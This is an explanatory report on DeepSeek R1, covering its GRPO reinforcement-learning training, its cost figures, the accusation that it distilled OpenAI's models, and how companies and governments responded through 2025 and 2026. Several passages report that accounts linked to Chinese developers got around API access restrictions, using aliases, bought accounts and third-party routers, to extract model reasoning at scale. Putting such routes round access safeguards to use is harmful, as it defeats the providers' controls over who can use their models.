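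| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 December 2024 | 98 | 32 |
| o3, announced but not released | OpenAI | 20 December 2024 | 99 | 31 |
| R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 130 | 0 |

OpenAI's lead was 130 days counting from when it reported o1's scores, or 46 days counting from when customers could use the full model. Both figures exclude the time OpenAI had o1 internally before September.

R1 didn't match o1 on every benchmark. In DeepSeek's comparison with the 17 December version of o1, R1 solved 79.8% of the 2024 AIME problems against o1's 79.2%, but it scored 71.5% against 75.7% on graduate-level science questions and 30.1% against 47.0% on short factual questions. On the 2025 AIME, which took place after R1's training, R1 solved 75% and o1 80%. DeepSeek had roughly caught up with OpenAI's best released model in mathematics, but OpenAI had already announced a better model, o3, which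 was "not-yet-widely-available" according to the newsletter article *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*.

DeepSeek released its preview only 69 days after o1-preview, which is very little time to start from nothing. It had already introduced GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1, in a February 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning, seven months before o1. OpenAI's announcement may have encouraged DeepSeek to devote more computing power to the idea, but it can't have been the source of the algorithm.

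### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, the pretrained model behind its V3 chatbot, which has 671 billion parameters (individual weights). It first trained this model with GRPO to produce R1-Zero, using problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic whose answers a program could check.

1. The model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, 512 attempts in all.
2. A program rewarded each attempt for a correct final answer, or for code that passed its tests. It gave a further reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format.
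3. DeepSeek turned the 16 rewards for each question into advantages $A_i$, positive for attempts above the average and negative for those below it.
4. DeepSeek adjusted the weights to increase the quantity

$$J=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_i\Big]$$

Here $G$ is 16, and $\rho_i$ is the probability the model now gives attempt $i$, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the attempt. The clip function keeps $\rho_i$ within set limits, so raising the probability of a good attempt beyond $1+\varepsilon$ times its original value brings no further gain. The last term is a small penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps. $D_i$ measures the distance from that copy, and $\beta$, the weight of the penalty, was 0.001.

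PPO, an older algorithm, usually needs a second network, often about as large as the model, to estimate how good an answer will be. GRPO uses the average score of the 16 attempts instead, which saves memory and computation.

Leaving the format reward aside, suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. Each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is +3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. GRPO therefore needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes. In DeepSeek's early trials, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on the AIME, while larger models did better.

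R1-Zero learned in this way without first imitating any worked solutions. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., peer-reviewed version, September 2025) reports that its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised the score to 86.7%. The model's reasoning traces grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became more frequent. But its output mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read.

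To make R1 more usable, DeepSeek collected correct solutions from R1-Zero. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, and a language model rewrote the rest, using theirs as examples. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand of the rewritten solutions and applied GRPO again, adding a reward for keeping to one language. The resulting model wrote several answers to each problem in a large set, and DeepSeek kept the correct and readable ones.

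These answers made up most of the final fine-tuning set of 804,745 samples. About 395,000 samples covered mathematics, 211,000 programming and 21,000 science or logic. The remaining 178,000 covered general tasks such as writing and translation, some of them reused from V3's fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning V3-Base on this set, DeepSeek ran 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning, using reward models for helpfulness and safety only in the last 400.

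The later stages improved mathematics only slightly, from R1-Zero's 77.9% on the AIME to R1's 79.8%. They improved general helpfulness much more, raising the score on AlpacaEval, a test in which another model judges the answers, from 24.7% to 87.6%. If DeepSeek's account is accurate, R1's reasoning ability came mostly from V3-Base and reinforcement learning, and the reasoning traces it was trained to imitate came from DeepSeek's own models.

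### Distillation compared with direct reinforcement learning

DeepSeek then used the 800,000 samples to fine-tune six smaller open-weight models, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 28.9% of the 2024 AIME problems, three times as many as GPT-4o did. DeepSeek also trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B directly with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, to test whether a small model could do as well without a teacher. The scores below are the percentage of problems solved per attempt, averaged over several attempts.

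| Training of the 32-billion-parameter base | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The distilled model scored higher than the one trained directly with reinforcement learning on every test, by the widest margin on the AIME. Reinforcement learning only brought the base model to about the level of QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's own reasoning model of the same size. DeepSeek concluded that small models gain more from distillation from a stronger model than from direct reinforcement learning, although advancing the frontier may still require larger base models and more reinforcement learning.

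The comparison leaves out the cost of training the teacher. A developer that already has R1, or can download it, doesn't bear that cost. DeepSeek used only about 5,000 chip-hours to create the fine-tuning data, worth $10,000 at the rental price it assumed. R1's users could read its full traces, unlike o1's users, and anyone could run the model to produce more.

But the experiment doesn't establish how DeepSeek trained R1. It shows that training on complete reasoning traces helps a much smaller model, whereas R1 is large and OpenAI gave o1's customers only summaries of its reasoning. The distilled model also scored lower than its teacher, which solved 79.8% of the AIME problems.

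### What the $5.6 million figure covers

DeepSeek's best-known cost figure, $5.576 million, is for V3, not R1. In its December 2024 technical report, DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip use by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours, training the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000.

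That figure covers only the final training run. DeepSeek expressly excluded earlier research and trial runs. The figure also leaves out salaries, data collection and the cost of buying the chips beyond their hourly rental price.

*DeepSeek-R1* gives a separate figure of $294,000 for R1, based on 147,000 chip hours at the same price. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours, creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000, and training R1 itself took 41,000. The estimate leaves out preparatory experiments on a smaller model. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* notes that the January version of the paper didn't include this estimate. The article also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training its foundational models had cost "much more" than $100 million. It isn't clear from Altman's remark what that sum covered, so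 the two figures can't be used to work out how much more efficient DeepSeek was.

By DeepSeek's figures, copying could have saved only a limited amount on the final training runs. V3 and R1 together cost about $5.87 million, and R1's own training was 5% of that. Even if OpenAI's answers had replaced all of R1's training, DeepSeek would still have had to pay for V3's pretraining. Copying could have saved more in research time and failed experiments, which these figures don't include.

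### The dispute over R1's origins

In late January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. Bloomberg reported that security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had noticed accounts taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in the autumn of 2024, and believed the accounts were linked to DeepSeek. OpenAI didn't publish the evidence, so outsiders couldn't check the link to DeepSeek or the amount of data.

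Account records of this kind can show who probably sent the prompts, how many there were and what answers came back, but not directly what the customer did with the answers. DeepSeek used OpenAI's models partly for ordinary testing, comparing R1 with GPT-4o and having GPT-4 Turbo judge some of the tests. Millions of prompts asking for worked solutions would be much harder to explain as testing, but OpenAI released no breakdown that would separate testing from other uses.

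The models' own answers also raised suspicions. In December 2024 TechCrunch found that V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. This could well result from fine-tuning on ChatGPT's answers, or from pretraining on the web, where people had been posting conversations with ChatGPT for two years. Google's Gemini had called itself a chatbot made by the Chinese company Baidu when users asked in Chinese, but this is weak evidence that Google had distilled Baidu's model. Developers also train models to give a particular name, and R1's fine-tuning data included examples about the model's identity, so a model that names itself correctly may still have learned from another company's answers.

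DeepSeek replied in detail when the R1 paper went through peer review at *Nature*, which published it on 17 September 2025. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. In the revised paper, they added that V3-Base's training text came only from ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek denied adding such answers on purpose in the last phase of pretraining.

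The admission matters because reinforcement learning with GRPO strengthens solutions that the base model already finds occasionally. DeepSeek credits the worked mathematics and code in V3-Base's training text with making those early successes possible. Some of that text may have come from ChatGPT, but it probably didn't come from o1, because DeepSeek gives July 2024 as the cutoff for V3-Base's knowledge, two months before o1 appeared. If that date is right, V3-Base could have learned from answers by GPT-4 and its contemporaries on the web, but not from o1's reasoning. Any help from o1 would have had to come in post-training.

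DeepSeek also reported an experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, before o1. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can improve reasoning in a model that never saw o1's output. But 22.3% is far below R1's 79.8%, and the base model could have learned from the answers of earlier American models.

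Independent replications support DeepSeek's account more strongly, although they can show only that copying o1 was unnecessary, not whether DeepSeek did it. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, told the journal that other laboratories' attempts suggested DeepSeek's method was probably good enough without OpenAI's examples, though he couldn't be completely sure DeepSeek hadn't used any. Huan Sun of Ohio State University found DeepSeek's reply "as convincing as what we could see in any publication".

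DeepSeek's reply to the referees also addressed only part of the suspicion. It covered reasoning examples, but not the other fine-tuning data that shapes a chatbot's style and general knowledge, some of which R1 shared with V3. In the V3 report, DeepSeek wrote that its earlier model V2.5 had produced the non-reasoning answers and that people had checked them, but V2.5 could itself have learned from ChatGPT. DeepSeek's fine-tuning data or OpenAI's account records would have helped to settle this, but neither company had published them when the *Nature* paper appeared.

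## 2025: how developers and governments answered DeepSeek R1

Besides copying, DeepSeek's rivals worried that R1 was good, free to download and, through DeepSeek's API, far cheaper than o1. A company that cut its prices or released an open-weight model in 2025 may have been responding to any of these concerns. To tell whether copying prompted a measure, it helps to check when it was taken, what reasons people gave for it, and whether it could have stopped a copier.

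David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models (*The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, Just Security, 2026). *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* (Nolan, 2025) reported the accusation on 29 January. Sacks expected the leading American companies to spend the next few months trying to prevent distillation, which he thought would slow down the "copycat models". Developers did restrict access in 2025, but they also cut prices, and OpenAI gave a model away.

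### Releases, prices and spending

Sam Altman responded to R1 a week after its release in a post on X, reproduced in Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* (2025). He called R1 impressive for its price, welcomed the new competitor and promised that "we will pull up some releases". He gave competition as his reason and didn't mention copying. This was the closest any statement that month came to announcing a race.

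OpenAI does not seem to have brought forward any major model. Its next reasoning model, o3-mini, came out on 31 January, about when Altman had said in December it would. The full o3 followed on 16 April, 117 days after OpenAI announced it, and in the meantime Altman had said that OpenAI would not release it separately. OpenAI may have hurried smaller products, but outsiders can't tell without its earlier schedule.

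There is better evidence that OpenAI shortened its testing. The Financial Times reported in April that OpenAI was giving some safety testers days with a new model instead of the months they once had, and the newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. In the same month OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its own rules for dangerous capabilities. The new version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts such behaviour when rivals are close. But OpenAI's closest rivals included Google and Anthropic, and both changes could have happened without any copying.

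Prices fell too. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens of R1's output, against OpenAI's $60 for o1. OpenAI priced o3-mini at $4.40, and in June it cut the price of o3 from $40 to $8. Some of this would have happened anyway. Amodei notes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (29 January 2025) that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after the original GPT-4, outscored it on almost every benchmark at about a tenth of the price, which is roughly a sixfold fall per year. The price of o3 fell fivefold in eight weeks, so OpenAI was probably reacting to competitors or had set the first price too high. Google was selling Gemini 2.5 Pro for $10 at the time, which explains the cut at least as well as R1 does.

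Stargate, the year's largest investment plan, can't have been a response to R1. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX announced it on 21 January, one day after DeepSeek released the model, and planned to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. Microsoft had announced $80 billion of data-centre spending on 3 January. Meta announced its plan to spend $60–65 billion in 2025 four days after R1's release, but companies take longer than that to prepare a budget of this size.

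If anything, investors expected R1 to reduce spending. Nvidia's shares fell about 17% on 27 January because a cheap model seemed to mean developers would need fewer chips. Amodei called the fall baffling. He argued that developers who learn to train a model for half the money spend the savings on a better model, because a better model is worth so much more. Altman also resisted the idea that future advances would cost less, according to The Standard's *Sam Altman Praises DeepSeek R1 and Promises More From OpenAI*. If Amodei and Altman are right, spending would have risen with or without R1, and its rise in 2025 is weak evidence of the effects of copying.

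### Why OpenAI gave a model away

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI said the larger model came close to its o4-mini on reasoning tests and ran on a single 80-gigabyte chip. Users could read the model's full reasoning traces, and the licence allowed almost any use, including distillation.

R1 very probably contributed to OpenAI's decision to release an open-weight model. On 31 January, in a Reddit question session, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history over open models and needed a different strategy, though he added that not all his colleagues agreed. He announced plans for an open-weight model two months later. After the model's release, he told CNBC that the world would otherwise have built mostly on Chinese open-weight models, and that this was a major factor in the decision.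 OpenAI was competing for developers who might choose DeepSeek's or Alibaba's free models.

In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of a model somewhat behind its best one, although fear of copying would have been a reason not to. Two days later it released GPT-5 but withheld its weights and raw reasoning traces. A company can share a weaker model in this way and still protect its lead.

OpenAI also released gpt-oss more slowly than one would expect in a pure race. It postponed the release twice, the second time to run more safety tests, explaining that weights can't be recalled once they are published. It fine-tuned versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even these stayed below its threshold for "High" risk.

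### Hidden traces and verified customers

After R1, customers expected to see models' reasoning traces, but the accusations against DeepSeek gave developers a reason to hide them. Amodei suspected that R1 attracted so much attention partly because it showed users its reasoning, while o1 didn't. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's product chief, said in the Reddit session that showing the full traces would help competitors distil the model, but that users wanted to see them. A week later OpenAI made o3-mini's reasoning summaries more detailed but kept the original traces hidden.

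Other developers moved towards OpenAI's position. When Grok 3 was introduced in February, Elon Musk said that xAI obscured part of the model's reasoning so that others couldn't immediately copy it. Anthropic let users read Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces the same month, but from Claude 4, in May, a second model summarised the long ones. Google also replaced Gemini's visible traces with summaries in May, which annoyed developers who had used the traces to find errors. Weil's and Musk's remarks are the clearest evidence from 2025 that fear of copying changed what a company did, because both men gave copying as the reason. OpenAI had already hidden o1's traces in 2024, before R1 was released.

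In April OpenAI began asking organisations to prove their identity before they could use its most advanced models through the API. Verification required a government-issued ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025). OpenAI said the purpose was to reduce unsafe use. Business Standard (2025) suggested a second purpose, preventing theft of intellectual property. OpenAI also required verification before API customers could receive summaries of o3's reasoning, which supports this reading because a person looking for dangerous instructions needs the answer much more than the reasoning.

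The ID check made copying harder but did not prevent it. One person could verify about four organisations a year, so a distiller who wanted 48 accounts within a year would need a dozen people with valid IDs, or a proxy reseller. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called the check a "baby step". In February 2026 OpenAI told a House committee that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had tried to get past its restrictions through third-party routers that hid the source of their requests (Taipei Times, 2026).

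### Secrecy inside OpenAI

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its internal security. According to SiliconANGLE's summary, *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), OpenAI used fingerprint scans for sensitive rooms, cut some systems off from outside networks, and blocked unapproved internet connections. Under a practice called "tenting", employees could discuss a project only with colleagues admitted to it.

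OpenAI had taken some of these measures before R1. In 2024 it developed o1 under tenting and made the two security appointments mentioned in the reports, naming Dane Stuckey as security chief and the retired general Paul Nakasone as a board member. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* reprints a passage in which the newspaper's sources say that security work began that year and accelerated after DeepSeek's release. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying* reports that OpenAI denied that any specific incident was behind the work.

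Both accounts could be true, but locked rooms and disconnected computers protect weights and methods and don't stop a distiller from buying answers through the API. If R1 prompted these measures, it did so by making OpenAI more afraid of leakage in general, particularly of espionage, which American officials were also warning about. The restrictions also slowed work between teams. One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing". OpenAI later relaxed the restrictions somewhat.

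The Decoder notes that DeepSeek reportedly made employees hand in their passports, and that the Chinese authorities advised AI specialists to avoid travelling to the United States. Although DeepSeek had made its weights public, either the company or the state was trying to stop its engineers from taking unpublished knowledge abroad.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China, but Chinese companies could still become customers through subsidiaries elsewhere. On 4 September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions, wherever it operates. A Singapore company with a Chinese majority owner therefore lost access, as did its own majority-owned subsidiaries.

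No American AI company had limited sales in this way before, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. A loss that large suggests the rule wasn't just for appearances, although Anthropic may also have gained goodwill in Washington.

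In its announcement, Anthropic first explained that Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, and that these companies could build applications for the military. Its second reason was copying, since the companies could use Claude to advance their own models "through techniques like distillation". The rule could stop a subsidiary that signs up under its real name, but it could do little against the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic complained of in 2026.

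Anthropic also wrote about keeping authoritarian states from developing frontier AI and about speeding up US energy projects so that American developers could build larger data centres. The secrecy prediction requires a promise to use a longer lead for safety work, and Anthropic didn't make one.

### What R1 proved about chip controls

The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but DeepSeek had still nearly caught up with OpenAI. Two essays published on 29 January 2025 reached opposite conclusions about the controls. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that they may be speeding up China's progress, because engineers short of computing power learn to use it more efficiently, and that broad controls cost American companies sales. In the other essay, Amodei argues that R1 made the controls even more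 important.

Amodei first argued that V3, the model underneath R1, was a good model at the expected price. He put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars, and guessed that the price of reaching a given capability falls about fourfold a year. He judged V3 to be about a factor of two behind the American models of a year earlier, so it should have cost about an eighth as much as they did. If Sonnet cost $40 million, for example, the trend predicts $5 million for V3, close to the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported. Amodei has an obvious interest in this comparison, since Anthropic's investors needed to hear that American developers were not wasting their money. Nobody outside Anthropic can check Sonnet's cost.

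He also argued that DeepSeek was not short of chips. It reportedly owned about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion and perhaps a third to a half of what a major American developer had. Some were types that the United States had not yet banned, some had probably arrived before a ban, and some appeared to have been smuggled. Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek had complied fully with the export controls.

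The rest of the argument is about efficiency. Suppose that a developer's effective computing power is the number of its chips, $C$, multiplied by how efficiently it uses them, $m$. The leader's advantage over a follower is then

$$\frac{m_L\,C_L}{m_F\,C_F}$$

where $L$ stands for the leader and $F$ for the follower. With a million chips against 100,000 and equal efficiency, the leader is ahead by a factor of 10. If scarcity drives the follower to become four times as efficient, the advantage shrinks to 2.5. Once the leader adopts the same techniques, it returns to 10. Brookings' claim needs the follower to keep its advantage in $m$ for some time. DeepSeek published its techniques, and Amodei expected American developers to adopt any that they hadn't already found. He also thought that by 2026 or 2027 the best models would need millions of chips, which is far too many to smuggle.

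DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but that the bans on advanced chips were. Both sides of the debate over export controls can use this statement. Greg Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, quoted it to a Senate subcommittee as proof that the controls work, in testimony excerpted by Albergotti (2025), in *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*. The statement is hard to reconcile with Amodei's view that DeepSeek was not much more constrained than American companies. But a chip shortage also gives a company good reason to look for the efficiency gains that Brookings describes. DeepSeek may have had help from Nvidia too. In a later letter, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party claims that Nvidia's own records show Nvidia's support allowed DeepSeek to improve R1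 dramatically.

Distillation challenges Amodei's argument more than efficiency does, because a distiller gets some of the benefit of the leader's chips. Amodei took no position on the reports of distillation and, for the purposes of his essay, accepted DeepSeek's description of its training. A year later, Just Security argued that distillation undercuts the chip controls "at the software layer". If R1 learned much from OpenAI's answers, it would be weaker evidence of Chinese efficiency and a reason to doubt that chip controls can preserve a lead while the API stays open.

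### What Congress wanted

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, the report of its investigation into DeepSeek, on 16 April 2025. The committee judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to build its model. It recommended wider export controls and stronger enforcement, and quoted an unnamed American AI executive who put the American lead at about three months rather than the 18 that some in the industry claimed. In January, Amodei had estimated the lead over V3 at seven to ten months.

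According to CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities*, people in the industry told the committee that DeepSeek employees had used aliases and international banking channels to buy "dozens" of accounts with American developers. An OpenAI executive wrote that an internal review had found DeepSeek employees getting around safeguards to extract reasoning from OpenAI's models. This went further than OpenAI's statements in January because it concerned reasoning and blamed DeepSeek employees. But the committee relied on the companies' word. Extraction also doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained R1 on the results, and its researchers later denied doing so to *Nature*'s referees.

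The committee also wanted limits on exporting AI models to China and a ban on federal purchases of Chinese ones, as Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a Profound Threat* reports. In May, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies asked Congress to make it a crime to intentionally distil a model in breach of its terms of service. In 2026, Just Security wrote that such a law would still take time and urged the Commerce Department to put DeepSeek on the Entity List.

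### The withdrawn rule and the H20

On 13 May the Commerce Department withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued on 15 January, five days before R1's release. The rule would have required licences for certain advanced chips worldwide and introduced the first American export controls on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025). Controls on weights would have covered one channel of leakage, but they couldn't have stopped a customer from collecting a model's answers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the department objected that the rule would burden companies and offend the dozens of countries it placed in a second tier. The same day, the department warned of the possible consequences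 of letting American chips be used to train or run Chinese AI models.

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China to comply with the earlier export controls. It is relatively weak for training models but good at running them, and reasoning models take a lot of computing to run because they write so much before answering. Nellis reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance ordered more H20s after R1 because their customers wanted DeepSeek's models. In April the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence for every sale of the chip to China, and Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion. The government's stated concern was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia faces $5.5B sales hit from new constraints on H20 chip exports* (2025).

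R1 may well have contributed to that decision by increasing demand for the H20 and showing what Chinese developers could do. That influence would have come from DeepSeek's success and its open weights. The stated reason does not concern distillation, and requiring a licence for chips does not stop a distiller from buying a model's answers.

Three months later the government reversed the decision. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States wanted to stay one step ahead of Chinese chipmakers so that China would keep buying American chips, and to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack" (Rabello, 2025, *Lutnick*). Sacks called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and wanted to take market share from the Chinese chipmaker Huawei (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). Lutnick also said the sales were part of a trade deal over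 rare-earth magnets that American manufacturers needed. China's commerce ministry disputed this and said Washington had acted on its own initiative (Pekingnology). According to Fortune (2025), Chinese pressure probably played a part, since Beijing had cut off rare-earth exports earlier in the year.

In a letter of 18 July published by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025), its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, objected, claiming that the H20 had "directly enabled" R1. DeepSeek says it trained both V3 and R1 on the H800, an earlier Nvidia chip, so the H20 probably helped in other ways, such as answering users' queries. Moolenaar's argument about quantity is stronger. An American official had estimated that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, while American companies would install more than 14 million AI chips of all kinds. Moolenaar concluded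 that Huawei couldn't replace the H20s if the United States withheld them.

Moolenaar proposed allowing only chips slightly better than those China could make itself, which is very close to Lutnick's "one step ahead". They disagreed about whether the H20 met that standard. Moolenaar thought it far surpassed anything China could produce in quantity.

### The H200 and the case for open models

Nvidia sold few H20s because Beijing, citing security, told companies to stop buying them. On 8 December 2025 Trump also allowed sales of the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. Sales of the newest generation, Blackwell, remained banned. The Express Tribune (2025), citing another outlet's source familiar with the discussions, reported that officials saw this as a compromise between banning all sales, which might help Huawei, and allowing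 sales of Nvidia's best chips.

R1 had some influence here, but in the opposite direction from the one Amodei had hoped for. Albergotti reported that some people in the White House believed the controls had more or less failed, and he himself pointed to DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models and Huawei's progress in hardware. Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) gives Huawei the main role. It cites one person familiar with the deliberations, who said that Trump saw less risk in the sale because Huawei already offered systems of comparable performance. That doesn't answer Moolenaar's point, since Huawei could match a system's performance and still be unable to build many such systems.

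In its AI Action Plan, published on 23 July, the administration calls for stricter enforcement of chip controls and more protection for American developers against spies and disloyal insiders. It also encourages American open-weight models, which it expects to become a standard in business and research around the world. R1's popularity made the case for such models more persuasive, but the plan had separate origins. Trump ordered it on 23 January, three days after R1's release and in his first week in office.

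These decisions make more sense as responses to different concerns. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* identifies two theories behind American chip policy. One is to deny China computing power so that its AI companies fall behind, and the other is to sell it enough to keep it dependent on American technology. American open-weight models serve the second aim, because developers who build on them have less reason to choose Chinese ones. Supporters of denial worry about what China will be able to do, while supporters of sales worry about whose products the world will use. R1 strengthened both fears because it was capable and popular.

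### Proposals for cooperation

The AI Action Summit, the year's most prominent meeting on AI governance, was held in Paris on 10 and 11 February, three weeks after R1's release. France had planned it long before. About 60 signatories, including China, endorsed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance warned in his speech against excessive regulation and partnerships with authoritarian governments. The declaration did not mention distillation or any limit on the pace of development.

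On 26 July, three days after the AI Action Plan, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI at a meeting in Shanghai. He complained of chip shortages and restrictions on the exchange of talent, and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. He was asking for technology to flow more freely, roughly the opposite of how American companies wanted to respond to copying.

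In October scientists and public figures, including some prominent Chinese researchers, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. They cited the danger of the technology itself. Nobody involved in these three proposals made the argument from the theory of coordination that copying had made a lead too short to be worth racing for.

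Amodei's essay shows why a leader might draw the opposite conclusion. He didn't expect parity with China to be stable, because he thought China could put more of its talent and money into military uses. He hoped chip controls would leave only the United States and its allies at the frontier, where their temporary lead might become lasting. A leader who believes this has no reason to seek an agreement with the follower, and will see the controls as more urgent the faster the follower catches up.

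Washington and Beijing struck bargains over trade in 2025, though in theory a leader could also offer a follower technology in exchange for restraint in AI. According to Lutnick, Washington offered chips in exchange for magnets. In the trade truce that followed in the autumn, Washington suspended until November 2026 a rule that automatically extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed ones. Anthropic had adopted a similar ownership test for its customers weeks before the government introduced that rule.

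## February to September 2026: the distillation campaigns that American companies and agencies reported

OpenAI published no evidence when it accused DeepSeek of distillation in January 2025. A year later, American companies began naming more developers, usually with figures. The White House issued a statement about Moonshot AI in July 2026. On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The accusers supplied every figure in the table.

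| Date (2026) | Accuser | Accused | Period covered | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | OpenAI, memo to Congress | DeepSeek employees | Past year | No count reported |
| 12 February | Google | Researchers and private companies worldwide | Previous few months | Over 100,000 prompts in one campaign |
| 23 February | Anthropic | MiniMax, Moonshot, DeepSeek | Weeks to months | Over 13 million, 3.4 million and 150,000 exchanges; about 24,000 accounts in all |
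| 10 June | Anthropic, letter to senators | Alibaba | 22 April–5 June | Over 28.8 million exchanges; almost 25,000 accounts |
| July | White House | Moonshot | Not given | No count reported |
| 8 September | NSA, CISA and FBI | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Zhipu (Z.ai) | Since at least late 2024 | "Millions" of exchanges, "billions" of tokens |
| 10 September | Anthropic | Alibaba | May–July | Over 151 million exchanges |
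| 10 September | Anthropic | Moonshot | May–July | Over 23 million exchanges |
| 10 September | Anthropic | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million exchanges |
| 10 September | Anthropic | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| 10 September | Anthropic | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 exchanges |
| 30 September | OpenAI | People associated with Moonshot, and others not identified | 1–28 July | Up to 16,000 requests on 24–25 July; over 15,000 users in all |

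The two Alibaba counts overlap from 1 May to 5 June, so they can't be added together. The units also differ, because Anthropic counts exchanges of every kind, while OpenAI's figure for July covers only requests that used one technique.

### OpenAI's memo and Google's report

OpenAI sent its memo to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party and released it publicly, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. In the memo, OpenAI described DeepSeek employees' attempts to get around its access restrictions and accused them of writing code to collect outputs for distillation, as Just Security notes. Code is the normal way to use an API, so the accusation depends on the code's purpose, and the passages that Just Security quotes don't explain how OpenAI established that purpose.

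According to Semafor, OpenAI says it uses machine learning and human reviewers to find customers who score its models' answers, try to extract reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data. Both distillers and businesses testing models may do all three. OpenAI also told the committee that distillation on its platform came largely from China and occasionally from Russia, the Taipei Times reports.

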